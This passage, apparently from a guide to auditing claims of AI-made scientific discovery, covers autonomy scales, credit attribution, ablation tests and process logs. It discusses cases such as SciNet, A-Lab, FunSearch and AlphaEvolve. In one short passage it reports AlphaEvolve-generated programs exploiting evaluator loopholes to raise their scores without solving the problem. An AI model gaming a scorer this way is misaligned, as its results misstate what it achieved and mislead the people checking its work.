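- **Level 5:** It identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods, with no human intervention in the discovery process.

King separates autonomy from ability, reliability and importance, so a level 3 system might make an important discovery and a level 5 system might produce trivial or incorrect work.

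Other scales use the same numbers for different things. Level 5 in *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) requires a system to outperform humans, which mixes autonomy with ability. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) gives A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, as an example of its level 5, "full autonomy", but on King's definitions a laboratory that runs its own experiments within a preset question is at level 3. The top level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) is 4, and humans still regularly review the work and change its direction at that level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines its levels by the user's role and treats autonomy as a design decision, so the same model can operate at any level. An auditor who reads that a system reached "level 4" should ask which scale was used and how it defines that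 level.

Even on a well-defined scale, a single autonomy level averages over very different kinds of work. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine people who had built a language model for mathematics rated how autonomously AI agents had handled eleven kinds of task. The agents reached level 4 out of 5 in running experiments and deploying the model, but only level 2 in designing its architecture and learning algorithm. The team was rating its own work, so the exact numbers may be too high or too low. But an overall level 3 would not accurately describe either group of tasks, and it would hide that the agents had the least autonomy in design, the work many readers would expect to produce a discovery.

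Xu and colleagues replace a single level of autonomy with four questions: who chooses the scientific objective, who chooses the next experiment or measurement, who handles the physical work and recovers from failures, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Two laboratories can answer these differently without either being more autonomous overall. In one, a robot prepares and measures samples from a script while a scientist chooses every experiment. In the other, an algorithm chooses the experiments and a technician carries them out. Only the second could support a claim that AI chose the decisive experiment.

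Tian and Narayanan divide mathematical work into four stages, with a scale for each. Formulation runs from F-0, where people supply a specific problem, to F-2, where AI originates the question. The solution can come from direct prompting (S-0), a long exchange (S-1) or an automated harness (S-2). For verification, they rate the reasoning from A-0, if nobody has fully checked it, to A-3, if a proof assistant has. They rate any numerical computation separately. Writing runs from T-0, where AI produces the text, to T-2, where people do most of the explaining.

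These scales have been applied to 24 recent results in information theory, and all 24 were F-0. For 11 of them, the public account didn't include enough detail to assign a solution mode. Someone auditing autonomy needs to know whether the model answered a short prompt or a mathematician guided it for weeks, and these 11 accounts don't make that clear.

The stages an AI system carried out can also differ between results in the same paper. Mahdavifar and Beirami report a proof of a conjecture about how much a one-bit summary of a string of bits can reveal about a noisy copy of the string. AI systems produced the proof and its detailed derivations under the two authors' general direction and feedback. When the paper extends the question to longer summaries, the authors chose the constructions and computations themselves. "AI-generated" would be roughly right for the first result but misleading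 for the second.

In DeepMind's own scheme, Feng and colleagues grade autonomy as H (primarily human), C (collaboration) or A (essentially autonomous), and mathematical significance from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). The eigenweights paper is A2, which means essentially autonomous, publishable research. Feng and colleagues add a "human-AI interaction card", which lists the main exchanges in order, with the person's requests on one side and the model's contributions on the other, and links to the raw prompts and outputs.

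The cards include much that the grades leave out. Feng and colleagues give two of their papers the same grade, C2. In one, on a problem about networks, Aletheia outlined a strategy and several key lemmas, and two mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs. In the other, Aletheia solved an Erdős problem, people generalised the solution, another DeepMind model proposed a further generalisation without a rigorous proof, and people extended and proved it. A reader would learn much more from the first paper than from the second about whether AI can plan a proof.

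A card starts with the first request someone types, and it leaves out failed attempts. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that successes are rare and that good intuition for what the system can do may be important for finding them. That intuition belongs in a contribution record because it helped to choose the problem. For the paper on networks, the authors gave the same prompt to several models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. This appears in a footnote to the main text but not on the card.

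The differences are easiest to see when all four schemes describe the same result.

| Scheme | What it records | How it would describe the eigenweights paper |
|---|---|---|
| King | One level for the amount of human intervention | Level 1, because people set each task, or level 3 if Aletheia's cycle of proposing, checking and revising proofs counts as a closed loop |
| Xu and colleagues | Who chooses the goal and the next step, does the work and judges the evidence | People chose the goal and the order of cases, Aletheia did the work on each case, and people made the final judgement |
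| Tian and Narayanan | A separate rating for each stage | F-0 for the question, S-2 for the solution, T-1 or T-2 for the writing |
| Feng and colleagues | A letter for autonomy and a number for significance | A2 |

The paper gets the highest grade for autonomy in DeepMind's scheme and the lowest for formulation on Tian and Narayanan's scale. Both grades are right, because work can count as "essentially autonomous" even if people posed the question. For an audit, a profile by stage is the better summary, if it also records how people selected the result. Tian and Narayanan's F-0 also needs a note of exactly what the system was asked, since it covers both a request to prove a conjecture and an open question about it.

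### What earns the word "discoverer"

Some people would reject even a perfect record as evidence that a machine discovered something. One group, whom Duede and Friedman call Cognitivists in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, think a discoverer needs certain mental capacities. The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini, for instance, argues that a finding must express the finder's competence in the field, and that the finder must have some insight into that competence. Others also require general knowledge of the subject.

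This view explains why most people wouldn't say that farmers made a scientific discovery when they struck fragments of the Terracotta Army while digging a well in China in 1974. The palaeontologists who found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil between fish and four-legged animals, did make one, because they used their knowledge to work out where to look. On the Cognitivist view, AI systems are in the farmers' position, or at least nobody can show otherwise. The systems' inner workings are opaque, so a correct output may come from an accidental feature of the training data. When a language model gives reasons for an answer, nobody knows whether those reasons produced it.

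Duede and Friedman reply with the discovery of pulsars. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, noticed a repeating signal on a radio telescope's chart recorder. She couldn't explain it, but she gathered more data and took it to Antony Hewish. Others later worked out what the signal was. If discovery required deep competence in astrophysics, she would not have discovered the pulsar, which Duede and Friedman consider absurd. The example is weaker against a modest competence requirement than a demanding one, since Bell Burnell knew the recorder's normal output well enough to see that this signal was different.

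Duede and Friedman propose instead that a discoverer succeeds in revealing or bridging an epistemic gap, which is a gap between what people know or expect and what is the case. Bell Burnell revealed such a gap, and the *Tiktaalik* team bridged one that biologists had already described. The farmers did neither, because they exposed the fragments by accident. A Cognitivist could answer that the difference between an accident and a success is simply competence, and Duede and Friedman don't fully rebut this. They point to what Bell Burnell did after noticing the signal, which required persistence more than expertise, but she still had to judge that the signal was worth pursuing.

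Duede and Friedman apply the gap account to a system that found a better rule for packing items into bins as the items arrive. Researchers wrote the scoring function and the program surrounding the rule, and a language model proposed versions of the rule over about a million cycles. Duede and Friedman credit the AI system because the researchers could not have found the rule alone, but the language model could not have found it without the scoring function either. The gap account is more useful to an auditor as a set of questions: what was the gap, who had already described it, and which step closed it? In this case, people had described the gap precisely, and the system closed it.

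Another objection is that a discoverer needs standing in the scientific community. Duede and Friedman accept that most AI systems lack this standing. They think the barrier is social and will probably disappear, though they don't propose giving machines prizes.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) takes the opposite position on credit. A working group drafted it after a conference of about sixty mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others at Leiden. The group holds that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans", not to automated systems, because AI "may obscure, but does not replace" the human labour behind a result. They ask mathematicians to disclose their tools, to look for the sources that made a result possible, and to say so when they cannot identify them. They also object to companies announcing results in press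 releases or blog posts, often without a paper. Even a paper doesn't always settle who did what. The blog post and report for a 2026 announcement about Claude and a group of enzymes describe the human role differently.

The Declaration is a sensible rule about who should receive credit and answer for mistakes, since a program can't retract a paper or defend it to a critic. But it can't replace an audit, because a rule that always credits people gives them the same credit whether Aletheia found a proof from the question alone or a mathematician typed in the key lemma. DeepMind's researchers follow a similar rule for authorship while claiming that Aletheia did all the mathematics in one paper, and the two positions are compatible. An auditor can avoid most of the dispute by writing "proposed", "proved", "selected" or "checked" instead of "discovered".

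### The same standard for people

The best objection to the idea of designer smuggling is that human scientists also inherit their concepts, instruments and problems. Bell Burnell didn't choose to build a radio telescope for her own purposes, and Hewish had given her the job of monitoring it. Mathematicians who solve an Erdős problem get full credit, although Erdős posed it. If this kind of help disqualified a machine, it would disqualify nearly every scientist too.

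The objection is correct, and it gives auditors a practical rule. They can ask what credit they would give a competent person who had received the same inputs as the system, including the chosen variables, the hints, the tools and the number of attempts. When Qin and Simon gave volunteers BACON's two columns, four of them found the formula. They would be credited with finding a formula in a table, not with discovering a law of planetary motion, and BACON deserves the same credit. A student who proves an Erdős problem from its published statement has solved it, and so has a system that does the same. If a supervisor supplied the key lemma, the student would have to acknowledge it, and the system's makers should too. A student who handed in a thousand answers, from which the supervisor picked the right one, would get little credit for judgement.

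Auditors should treat inspiration from a person and inspiration from a machine the same way, whether or not they decide to count it. Feng and colleagues grade a paper as primarily human if a conversation with AI led a mathematician to the key idea but the AI contributed no mathematics, even if the research might never have happened without that conversation. By the same reasoning, a human remark that led Aletheia to a key idea would not change Aletheia's autonomy grade, though most auditors would call that remark a hint and want it in the record.

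*Evaluating mathematical merit*, by Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, applies a common baseline differently. It would subtract from a paper's human contribution everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, leaving work such as choosing the problem, reformulating it or creating new concepts. This may be a reasonable way to judge which human work is still scarce, but it doesn't establish who did what. A lemma that a mathematician proved by hand would stop counting as a human contribution once standard AI tools could prove it, even though a person had done the work.

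The comparison with a person has limits, because no one has read as much as a large language model and few people could make a million attempts. An auditor can't give a human volunteer the model's training data, but can still record what the model had access to and how many attempts it made. The comparison is simple for the varnish company. If a statistician had received the three columns and found the formula, the statistician would deserve credit for fitting it and the engineer for choosing the columns. The credit should be divided the same way when a program does the fitting.

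## Testing the representation, the data and the scoring rule

Once an auditor has a specific claim and a contribution record, they can test which human choices the result depended on. The auditor first lists everything people chose or supplied before the system began: the columns of data, the rows they dropped, the units and coordinates, the operations the system could use, the maximum length of an answer, the scoring rule and any starting program. A paper usually describes some of these, and the code and configuration files contain the rest. The list should include default settings, because somebody chose those too.

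Next, the auditor labels each item with what a person needed to know to choose it. In the varnish case, the engineer could have set a time limit without knowing anything about drying. Allowing only products and powers required a general idea of what physical formulas look like. Deleting seventeen particular columns required an opinion about this formula, so the auditor should test that choice first.

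Hindsight makes the marking unreliable. Once people have seen a formula containing thickness, humidity and air speed, those look like the obvious columns to keep. A better test is to give the names of all twenty columns to several varnish chemists who haven't seen the result, and ask each to pick three. If they all pick the engineer's three, her choice took only common knowledge of the trade. If they disagree, she probably supplied something more.

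The auditor then reruns the system with one item changed at a time. The original and altered versions need the same amount of computing. Each also needs several runs, because most search programs use random numbers and one failed run proves little. Changes can interact, so the auditor may also want to run every reasonable combination, a method called multiverse analysis.

| Change | How to make it | Result that counts against the claim | Innocent explanation to rule out |
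|---|---|---|---|
| Add irrelevant variables | Add columns of random numbers, and real measurements unrelated to the answer | The system loses the law, or puts an irrelevant column in it | The search is larger and needs more time |
| Rename variables | Replace "humidity" with "x7" and reorder the columns | A system that reads words does much worse, perhaps because it had recalled a formula from the names | The names also told it the units, which a scientist would have known |
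| Change coordinates or units | Convert Celsius to kelvin, or angles to positions on a grid | The law disappears, although the new columns contain the same information | The law is longer in the new form and exceeds the size limit |
| Restore discarded data | Put back excluded rows and columns from the raw files | The law holds only for the rows people kept | The excluded rows came from a documented fault, such as a broken sensor |
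| Add noise | Add random errors, starting at the size that real instruments make | The law disappears at realistic levels of error | Accuracy falls gradually, as it would for any method |
| Replace the scoring rule | Use a generic measure, such as prediction error on new data | Only the original rule leads to the law | The generic rule rewards trivial answers |
| Remove the law | Shuffle one column, so that its values no longer match their rows | The system still reports a law, with as good a score | The other columns are related to each other |

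Some changes of units are harder tests than others. Converting minutes to seconds only multiplies a column by sixty, so a failure there usually points to a bug. Moving the zero of a scale can remove information that helped the program find the law. For example, the volume of a gas at constant pressure is roughly proportional to its temperature in kelvin. A program that can only multiply and divide can find this law from temperatures in kelvin but not in Celsius, because it would first have to add 273.15 to each Celsius value. Physicists worked out where to put absolute zero partly from the behaviour of gases, so a kelvin column gives the program part of the law.

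Running a system on shuffled data shows how often it finds laws that aren't there. An auditor could make a hundred copies of the varnish data, shuffle the drying times in each, run the program on every copy, and count how often it returns a formula that scores as well as the published one. If it does so on thirty copies, a good score is weak evidence of a law.

### How much information a choice supplies

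If the possible answers are few enough to count, an auditor can quantify the effect of a designer's choice. BACON received two columns for Kepler's third law, the distance D and the period P. Suppose a program tries every formula of the form Dᵃ × Pᵇ, where a and b are nonzero whole numbers from −3 to 3. Each exponent has six possible values, so there are 36 candidates. Two of them, D³/P² and its inverse, P²/D³, are the same for every planet, while the other 34 vary. A random guess therefore has a 1 in 18 chance of expressing the law.

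Now suppose the table has ten columns, including the planets' brightness and size, and the program must also choose which two to combine. Ten columns make 45 pairs, so there are 45 × 36 = 1,620 candidates. If no other pair produces a constant, two of these candidates express the law, and a random guess has a 1 in 810 chance of being right.

Preselecting D and P therefore improves the odds by a factor of 45. Each doubling of the odds counts as one bit, so the person who chose the columns supplied log₂(45), or about 5.5 bits. Finding the law among the remaining 36 candidates takes log₂(18), or about 4.2 bits. By this count, more than half of the total 9.7 bits came from choosing the columns.

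If some help changes a search's probability of success from p to q, the help is worth log₂(q/p) bits. William Dembski and Robert Marks called this quantity "active information" in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. He and Marks argued that computer simulations of evolution succeed because programmers give them information about the target and that, by the same reasoning, biological evolution needs an outside source of information.

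There are good objections to the biological argument. In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007), the mathematician Olle Häggström had already criticised Dembski's earlier reasoning for assuming, in effect, that similar DNA sequences are no more alike in fitness than unrelated ones. Similar sequences usually are more alike in fitness, and evolution can exploit this without anyone having arranged it. Biological evolution also has no target fixed in advance. A high value of log₂(q/p) doesn't identify a designer either. Gravity and the shape of the land are enough to make rainwater reach the sea far more reliably than a random walk would.

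Auditors can use the ratio without accepting any of the biology, because they already know that people built the system and can check the contribution record to see who supplied what. But the result depends heavily on the baseline they choose. If any competent astronomer would have narrowed the ten columns to four, there were only six possible pairs, and picking the right one supplied 2.6 bits. If the program could also have combined three columns at a time, there would have been 27,540 candidates, and preselecting D and P would have supplied 9.6 bits. All three figures are correct, so the auditor should choose a baseline before calculating anything, state it beside the result, and preferably report results for both a generous baseline and a strict one.

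For most modern systems nobody can count the candidates, but an auditor can estimate p and q from reruns. If a system succeeds in 90 of 100 runs with the original columns and in 9 of 100 when the discarded columns are restored, deleting them was worth log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. If it never succeeds in 100 runs without that help, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, so the help was probably worth at least about five bits.

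### The physics in Schmidt and Lipson's scoring rule

A program built by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University shows how much a scoring rule can contain. For *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), they tracked the motion of carts on an air track and of single and double pendulums, then ran the program on the measurements. They reported that it found energy laws and equations of motion "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

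The program starts from random formulas, mutates and recombines them, and keeps those that score best. To score a formula, it estimates from the data how fast one variable changes relative to another, derives the same ratio from the formula, and measures how closely the two agree. Schmidt and Lipson chose this rule because rewarding every formula that stays constant would also reward sin²x + cos²x, which equals 1 whatever the pendulum does.

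Several of the inputs required knowledge of mechanics. The cameras recorded markers in three dimensions, but Schmidt and Lipson converted these positions into the angles of the pendulum's arms, as they explain in their *Supporting Online Material* (2009). They also acknowledged that the choice of variables influences the type of law the program finds. The program found the circle along which a pendulum moves when given only positions, energy laws when given velocities, and equations of motion when given accelerations.

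The choice of data had a similar effect. The program produced the conservation of angular momentum when given chaotic swings of the double pendulum, where that law is only approximately true. It produced approximations that hold for small angles when given slow swings, and the exact energy law when Schmidt and Lipson combined the two sets. An auditor would want to know whether they combined the data before or after seeing the separate results.

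They also tested the program with some mathematical operations removed. With sine and cosine available, it described the single pendulum by ω² − 19.6 cos θ, where θ is the angle and ω is how fast the angle changes. Without cosine, it used a shifted sine. Without either, it returned ω² + 9.71θ² − 0.70θ⁴, which is close to the exact law, whose polynomial expansion has coefficients of 9.8 and −0.82. Supplying cosine made the law neater, but the program could find the relationship without it.

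Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, showed that the published scoring rule for systems with more than two variables gives every formula the same score. This happens because the supposedly predicted ratio already contains the measured one.

For example, suppose x is changing twice as fast as y, and the candidate formula is x + 3y. When y increases by one, x increases by two, so the formula's value increases by 3 + 2 = 5. When x increases by one, y increases by half, so the value increases by 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. Dividing 5 by 2.5 gives 2, which matches the data exactly. But 7x − y gives 13 and 6.5, and their ratio is also 2. When Hillar and Sommer applied the published rule to Schmidt and Lipson's own data for an oscillator, the score stayed flat as they varied the formula.

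Since the program did find real laws, Hillar and Sommer inferred that its code used a different rule, probably one with ordinary partial derivatives. If so, the energy function of a mechanical system gets a top score because it obeys Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics. With one sign reversed, the rule amounts to Newton's second law for some systems. Schmidt and Lipson had written that they changed such signs to search for different types of law. Hillar and Sommer concluded that the claim to have used no prior knowledge of physics appears to be false.

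*Science* rejected their comment. An earlier version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, dates from 2009, and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal that year.

Hillar and Sommer are right about the published formula, as anyone can check with algebra. The amount of physics in the probable rule depends on the system. For a single position and its velocity, calculus shows that the version that finds energy only requires a formula to stay constant over time, which is what "conserved" means. With several positions, a rule that applies the same requirement to each position and its velocity separately is much more selective. In simple systems the energy satisfies it, while angular momentum generally doesn't, so the rule would favour energy for reasons that come from mechanics.

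This looks more like undisclosed engineering than like planting one answer. The rule contained information about mechanics in general, and it worked on several devices with different laws. But readers couldn't judge what the rule contained, because the published version doesn't work. A better claim would be that the program found the energy function of a double pendulum from its angles and velocities, using a rule suited to mechanical laws. To test how much the rule contributed, an auditor could keep its signs the same for all the devices, give the program the raw marker positions, and try a rule that rewards any nontrivial constant.

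### What SciNet's inputs and task fixed

Physicists at ETH Zürich built SciNet, a neural network, to find useful physical variables. A typical headline about it was Freethink's *A neural network discovered Copernicus' heliocentricity on its own*. The American Physical Society (APS) reported that SciNet had switched to a Sun-centred view without an explicit instruction to do so. It is literally true that SciNet had no such instruction, but its inputs and task left it few alternatives.

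Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, gave a neural network called SciNet the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth in a given week. It had to predict both directions for up to fifty weeks afterwards. Its encoder compressed the two input directions into two internal numbers. Another part of the network added a fixed amount to each internal number for every week that passed, and a decoder turned the results back into directions. After training, the internal numbers were weighted sums of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

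The rule about fixed weekly steps excludes the most obvious Earth-centred description. Seen from the Earth, Mars sometimes slows down, stops and moves backwards, so its direction can't change by the same amount every week. Iten and colleagues simulated the observations with circular orbits and constant speeds, so each planet's direction from the Sun does change by a fixed amount every week. They acknowledged that SciNet uses Sun-centred angles "when forced" to find variables that change very simply over time.

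The input also contained half of the answer. The direction from the Earth to the Sun is opposite to the direction from the Sun to the Earth, so adding 180° to the Sun's angle gives the Earth's Sun-centred angle. SciNet still had to work out the Sun-centred angle of Mars, which takes more geometry. But the two input numbers determine that angle too, because the Earth is inside the orbit of Mars, so a line from the Earth towards Mars crosses that orbit at only one point.

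People also supplied the word "heliocentric". In *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (*Nautilus*, 2019), Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis objected that SciNet has no representation of anything revolving, and that its two numbers could just as well be masses or electric charges. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model supports their objection. In its simplest form, it puts Mars on a small circle whose centre moves round the Earth on a larger one. The angle of Mars as seen from the Sun gives the position of that centre, and the angle of the Earth as seen from the Sun determines where Mars is on the small circle. The heliocentric model uses the same two angles, so SciNet's numbers can't show which body is in the middle.

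Real observations would have been much harder to work with. Marcus and Davis point out that the orbit of Mars is tilted by 1.8° relative to the Earth's, so the planet also moves north and south across the sky. Its orbit is also not a perfect circle, so its angle as seen from the Sun can be more than ten degrees ahead of or behind where steady motion would put it. An auditor should therefore replace the simulated directions with real ones. If SciNet's predictions then fail, the simulation had removed much of the difficulty astronomers faced.

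Another choice to test is how many internal numbers the network is given. For a damped pendulum, Iten and colleagues gave SciNet three, and it left one almost unused, which is good evidence that it could work out how many it needed. For the solar system, they gave it exactly two. Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, reran the solar example with a modified network. They dropped the fixed weekly step and chose how many internal numbers to use by trying several options, and the network still arrived at Sun-centred angles. SciNet's result therefore holds without two of the most suspicious choices. But Li and colleagues kept the simulated circular orbits, so they didn't test the data.

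SciNet found a simple set of variables for two simulated bodies moving steadily in circles. Iten and colleagues called this a toy example. It is a reasonable demonstration of the method, but it isn't evidence that a network given the observations available to Copernicus would reach his theory.

### How ordered crystals made known materials look new

The representation affected the claim of novelty for A-Lab, the robotic materials laboratory. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted. The targets came from a database of calculated materials, and calculations had predicted they would be stable or nearly so.

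Such calculations normally represent a crystal as ordered, meaning that each position in its repeating pattern holds one particular element. In many real crystals, two elements share a set of positions more or less at random. If a program assigns those two elements to fixed positions, it produces a different structure, which a database can list as a separate compound that nobody has made, even though a chemist may have described the disordered crystal decades ago.

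X-ray diffraction can often distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one, because ordering produces extra lines in the pattern. But these extra lines can be faint, and software that fits only ordered structures can't identify a disordered one. If the robot makes the known disordered material, the software may match that material's main lines to the predicted ordered structure and wrongly record a new compound.

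Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined A-Lab's diffraction data and concluded that none of the reported materials were new. They found that about two thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and that most of the rest were already in the literature. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute.

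In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature*, A-Lab's developers Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged the concerns about both the identification of the structures and the claims of novelty. They revised the count to 36 successes out of 57. They explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, and that they counted partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as the same material. Leeman and colleagues treat a disordered compound as different from the predicted ordered one, so they don't count making it as a success. A-Lab's developers consider it close enough. The developers' definition may be reasonable for testing whether a robot can make roughly the intended material. But it can't support a claim to have discovered new materials, because "new to the platform" means only that a material was absent from the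 software's data, and chemists may already have known about it.

The success rate in Di Gianluca and colleagues' experiment depends heavily on how success is defined. They tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly stable. Only three formed an ordered structure that a database had predicted to be stable and that nobody had reported before. Three others formed in the predicted structure but were not entirely new, and ten formed disordered versions. The success rate is therefore 3 out of 34 if only the first group counts, and 16 out of 34 if all three groups do.

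They also found that databases are unreliable for checking novelty. They had relied mainly on databases to screen out known compounds, but a more thorough literature search later showed that chemists had already reported three of the 34 and had listed the composition of a fourth in 1974. One compound labelled "theoretical" in a database appears in the standard collection of known crystal structures.

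An auditor of a materials claim should therefore have a crystallographer fit both ordered and disordered models to each diffraction pattern, and search the literature by composition instead of relying on database labels. Running the software on patterns from known disordered compounds, mixed in with the others, would also help. If it reports these as new ordered materials, the auditor can estimate how many of its other discoveries come from the same mistake. The auditor can also check for likely disorder with less work, before anyone makes the material. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a model that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's composition alone. It gave at least 51 per cent for nine of the ten compounds that turned out disordered, but 20 per cent or less for the three new ones.

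### The evaluator and the skeleton in evolutionary coding

Systems that evolve computer programs depend on human choices in the code that people supply. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system than AlphaEvolve, has a language model write many versions of a function and keeps the ones that score well (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). People write the evaluator, which scores each version, and usually a skeleton, which is a program with one missing function for the model to fill in.

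One problem given to FunSearch was to find the largest possible set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. Each coordinate can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are 6,561 points. The skeleton takes the points in order of priority and adds each one to the set unless it would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

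Here an auditor can calculate what the skeleton achieves alone. If every point has the same priority and the program takes them in counting order, from 00000000 to 22222222, it selects the 256 points that contain no 2s. The skeleton supplies a valid method and a respectable set, and the priorities raise the total from 256 to 512. This supports the claim that FunSearch found the record set, as long as the claim mentions the skeleton. A stricter test would have the model write the whole program and check whether it finds a method as good as adding points one at a time.

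The evaluator in this problem counts points and checks for lines. It passes the rough test for smuggling, because people would have written the same evaluator whatever the best set turned out to be. Suppose they had added a bonus for symmetrical sets because they suspected that the best one was symmetrical. The evaluator would contain a guess about the answer, and a rerun without the bonus would show how much the guess had helped. In a related problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed a symmetry in a program that FunSearch had written, restricted the next search to solutions with that symmetry, and got a better result. They disclosed this, so it isn't smuggling, but they share the credit for the later result.

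AlphaEvolve can rewrite much more of a program than FunSearch can, but it still starts from human decisions. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the user provides a plain-language statement of the problem, an initial program (typically a naive solution), and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve can't change. An AI assistant may draft all three from the user's description, and the user can then test and edit the drafts. An auditor should therefore record who wrote each part of the evaluator, instead of assuming that a mathematician wrote all of it.

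Users also change the evaluator during a project. AlphaEvolve's programs sometimes raise their score without solving the problem, for instance by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandles, and the user then has to close the loophole. Most such repairs only enforce the rules of the problem, so they carry no information about the answer. But a user who keeps adjusting the evaluator until the results look promising may be adding hints as well. The auditor can separate the hints from the repairs by taking the first version of the evaluator, adding only the changes needed to reject invalid answers, and rerunning the search from the original starting program.

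## Testing the prompts, the software around the model and human steering

An evaluator is a file that an auditor can read later, but much of what people tell a language model in conversation is lost unless somebody saves it. To check the contribution record, which summarises who decided what, an auditor needs the raw record in the process log. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of machine-checked mathematics, argue that evaluation should cover a whole workflow, with its versions, instead of a final answer. They would keep the target statement, the configuration of the model and its tools, the intermediate results, the computing used, the human interventions and the history of reviews.

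Each gap in the log leaves a question that no later test can fully settle.

| What to keep | What nobody can decide without it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, including the system message (standing instructions the model receives before the first request) and any text the harness inserts | Whether the model had an idea or read it |
| The harness code, in the version that ran | Whether the software chose the route, for instance by splitting the problem into the right parts |
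| The exact model, its settings, and the tools and files it could use | Whether a rerun fails because a hint is missing or because the model has changed |
| Restarts, with the reason and any text the new run inherited | Whether a "fresh" run began with the lessons of a failed one |
| Human messages, with times | Whether a person suggested the key step before or after the model did |
| Abandoned runs | Whether people stopped runs that had crashed or runs that were heading for the wrong answer |
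| The model's drafts, before anyone edited them | Which gaps people filled in |

*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) shows why it matters when a model receives each file. Anthropic's model Claude analysed a laboratory's raw measurements of a chemical sample and suggested that four peaks came from hydrogen atoms attached to nitrogen or oxygen. It proposed a standard check, adding heavy water to see whether those peaks shrank. The laboratory had already run that check but gave Claude the file only after Claude proposed it. The proposal was therefore Claude's own, but it would have been no evidence of that if the file had arrived first.

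Researchers can keep full logs even for large projects. For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Google DeepMind's researchers followed eleven mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, about 200 each. The researchers logged every configuration, starting program, evaluation function and tree of candidates. Memory would have been a poor substitute, since one mathematician found it "really difficult" to tell experiments apart and had to open each one to see what was different.

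### Sorting the human messages

Before rerunning anything, an auditor can read the human messages and label each by how much it reveals about the answer. Suppose the varnish company now has a language-model agent and announces that the agent found a faster drying schedule for the factory's oven on its own. The key step is to let the oven cool halfway through, so that solvent escapes before the surface seals. A simulator can test whether a schedule works. The log contains two days of messages between an engineer and the agent.

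| Type of message | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | "Keep going, there is plenty of time" | Nothing, if the engineer sends it whatever the agent has just done |
| Error report | "This schedule leaves the varnish soft" | That one candidate is wrong, and perhaps why |
| Choice between routes | "Work on the temperature, not the fans" | Where to look for the answer |
| Key idea | "What if the oven cooled down halfway?" | Most of the answer |

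An auditor can't label a message by its wording alone. "Are you sure?" is an error report if the engineer sends it only after bad schedules, even though it looks like encouragement. An error report that only repeats the simulator's output gives the agent no new information. Engineers often phrase a key idea as a polite question. The auditor should therefore read each message with what came before it, and have two people label the messages separately without knowing which runs succeeded.

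People can do a lot to steer a system without mentioning a solution. A mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study was trying to solve a problem with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible. A DeepMind team member reported that AlphaEvolve easily reached n hyperplanes, or n − 1 with the mathematician's hint, but then searched blindly because the score didn't show whether it was getting closer. When the mathematician asked about partial scores, the team member suggested rewarding five hyperplanes that covered almost everything. The mathematician warned that 99 per cent is very different from 100 per cent in this kind of problem, so the team member proposed a heavy penalty for every missed edge. The team member's diagnosis was an error report, and changing the score was a choice between routes. The exchange also gives a rough measure of the hint's effect, which was to reduce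 the number of hyperplanes by one.

Decisions to stop or restart a run need labels too. The mathematicians typically launched short experiments, watched the scores, and restarted modified versions before committing to runs of several days. They often knew what kind of answer they wanted. One described a score of −0.5 as "the interesting region" and doubted that the run would get there. Someone who ends such runs early is using the answer they expect to decide which searches continue.

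Every participant in the study had a 45-minute introductory session, with help in formulating a first question, and could then ask the team's mathematicians for advice. The study can't show how much this help mattered, because no group worked without it. DeepMind's researchers are open about the help and describe AlphaEvolve as an instrument that experts steer. Any report of the resulting papers should describe it the same way.

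### Rerunning with fewer hints

Labels record what a message revealed, but the auditor can only find out whether the system needed that information by rerunning it without the information. The auditor starts with the least informative prompt that still defines the task. For the oven, this would contain the simulator, the permitted temperatures and the goal. Somebody who doesn't know the answer should write the prompt, because someone who does can reveal part of it by accident. For example, "The temperature may change at any time, up or down" is accurate, but most people would not add "or down" unless they knew about the cooling step.

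If the system succeeds from this prompt about as often as before, it did not need the messages. If it fails, the cause may be minor, such as a missing unit or file format. The auditor should fix those problems, then add the hints back one at a time, from least to most revealing, with the same computing budget at each step. Here are invented results for the oven, with 50 runs per step.

| Messages included | Runs that found the schedule |
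|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Encouragement | 12% |
| Encouragement and error reports | 18% |
| The same, plus the advice to work on temperature | 30% |
| The same, plus the cooling idea | 80% |

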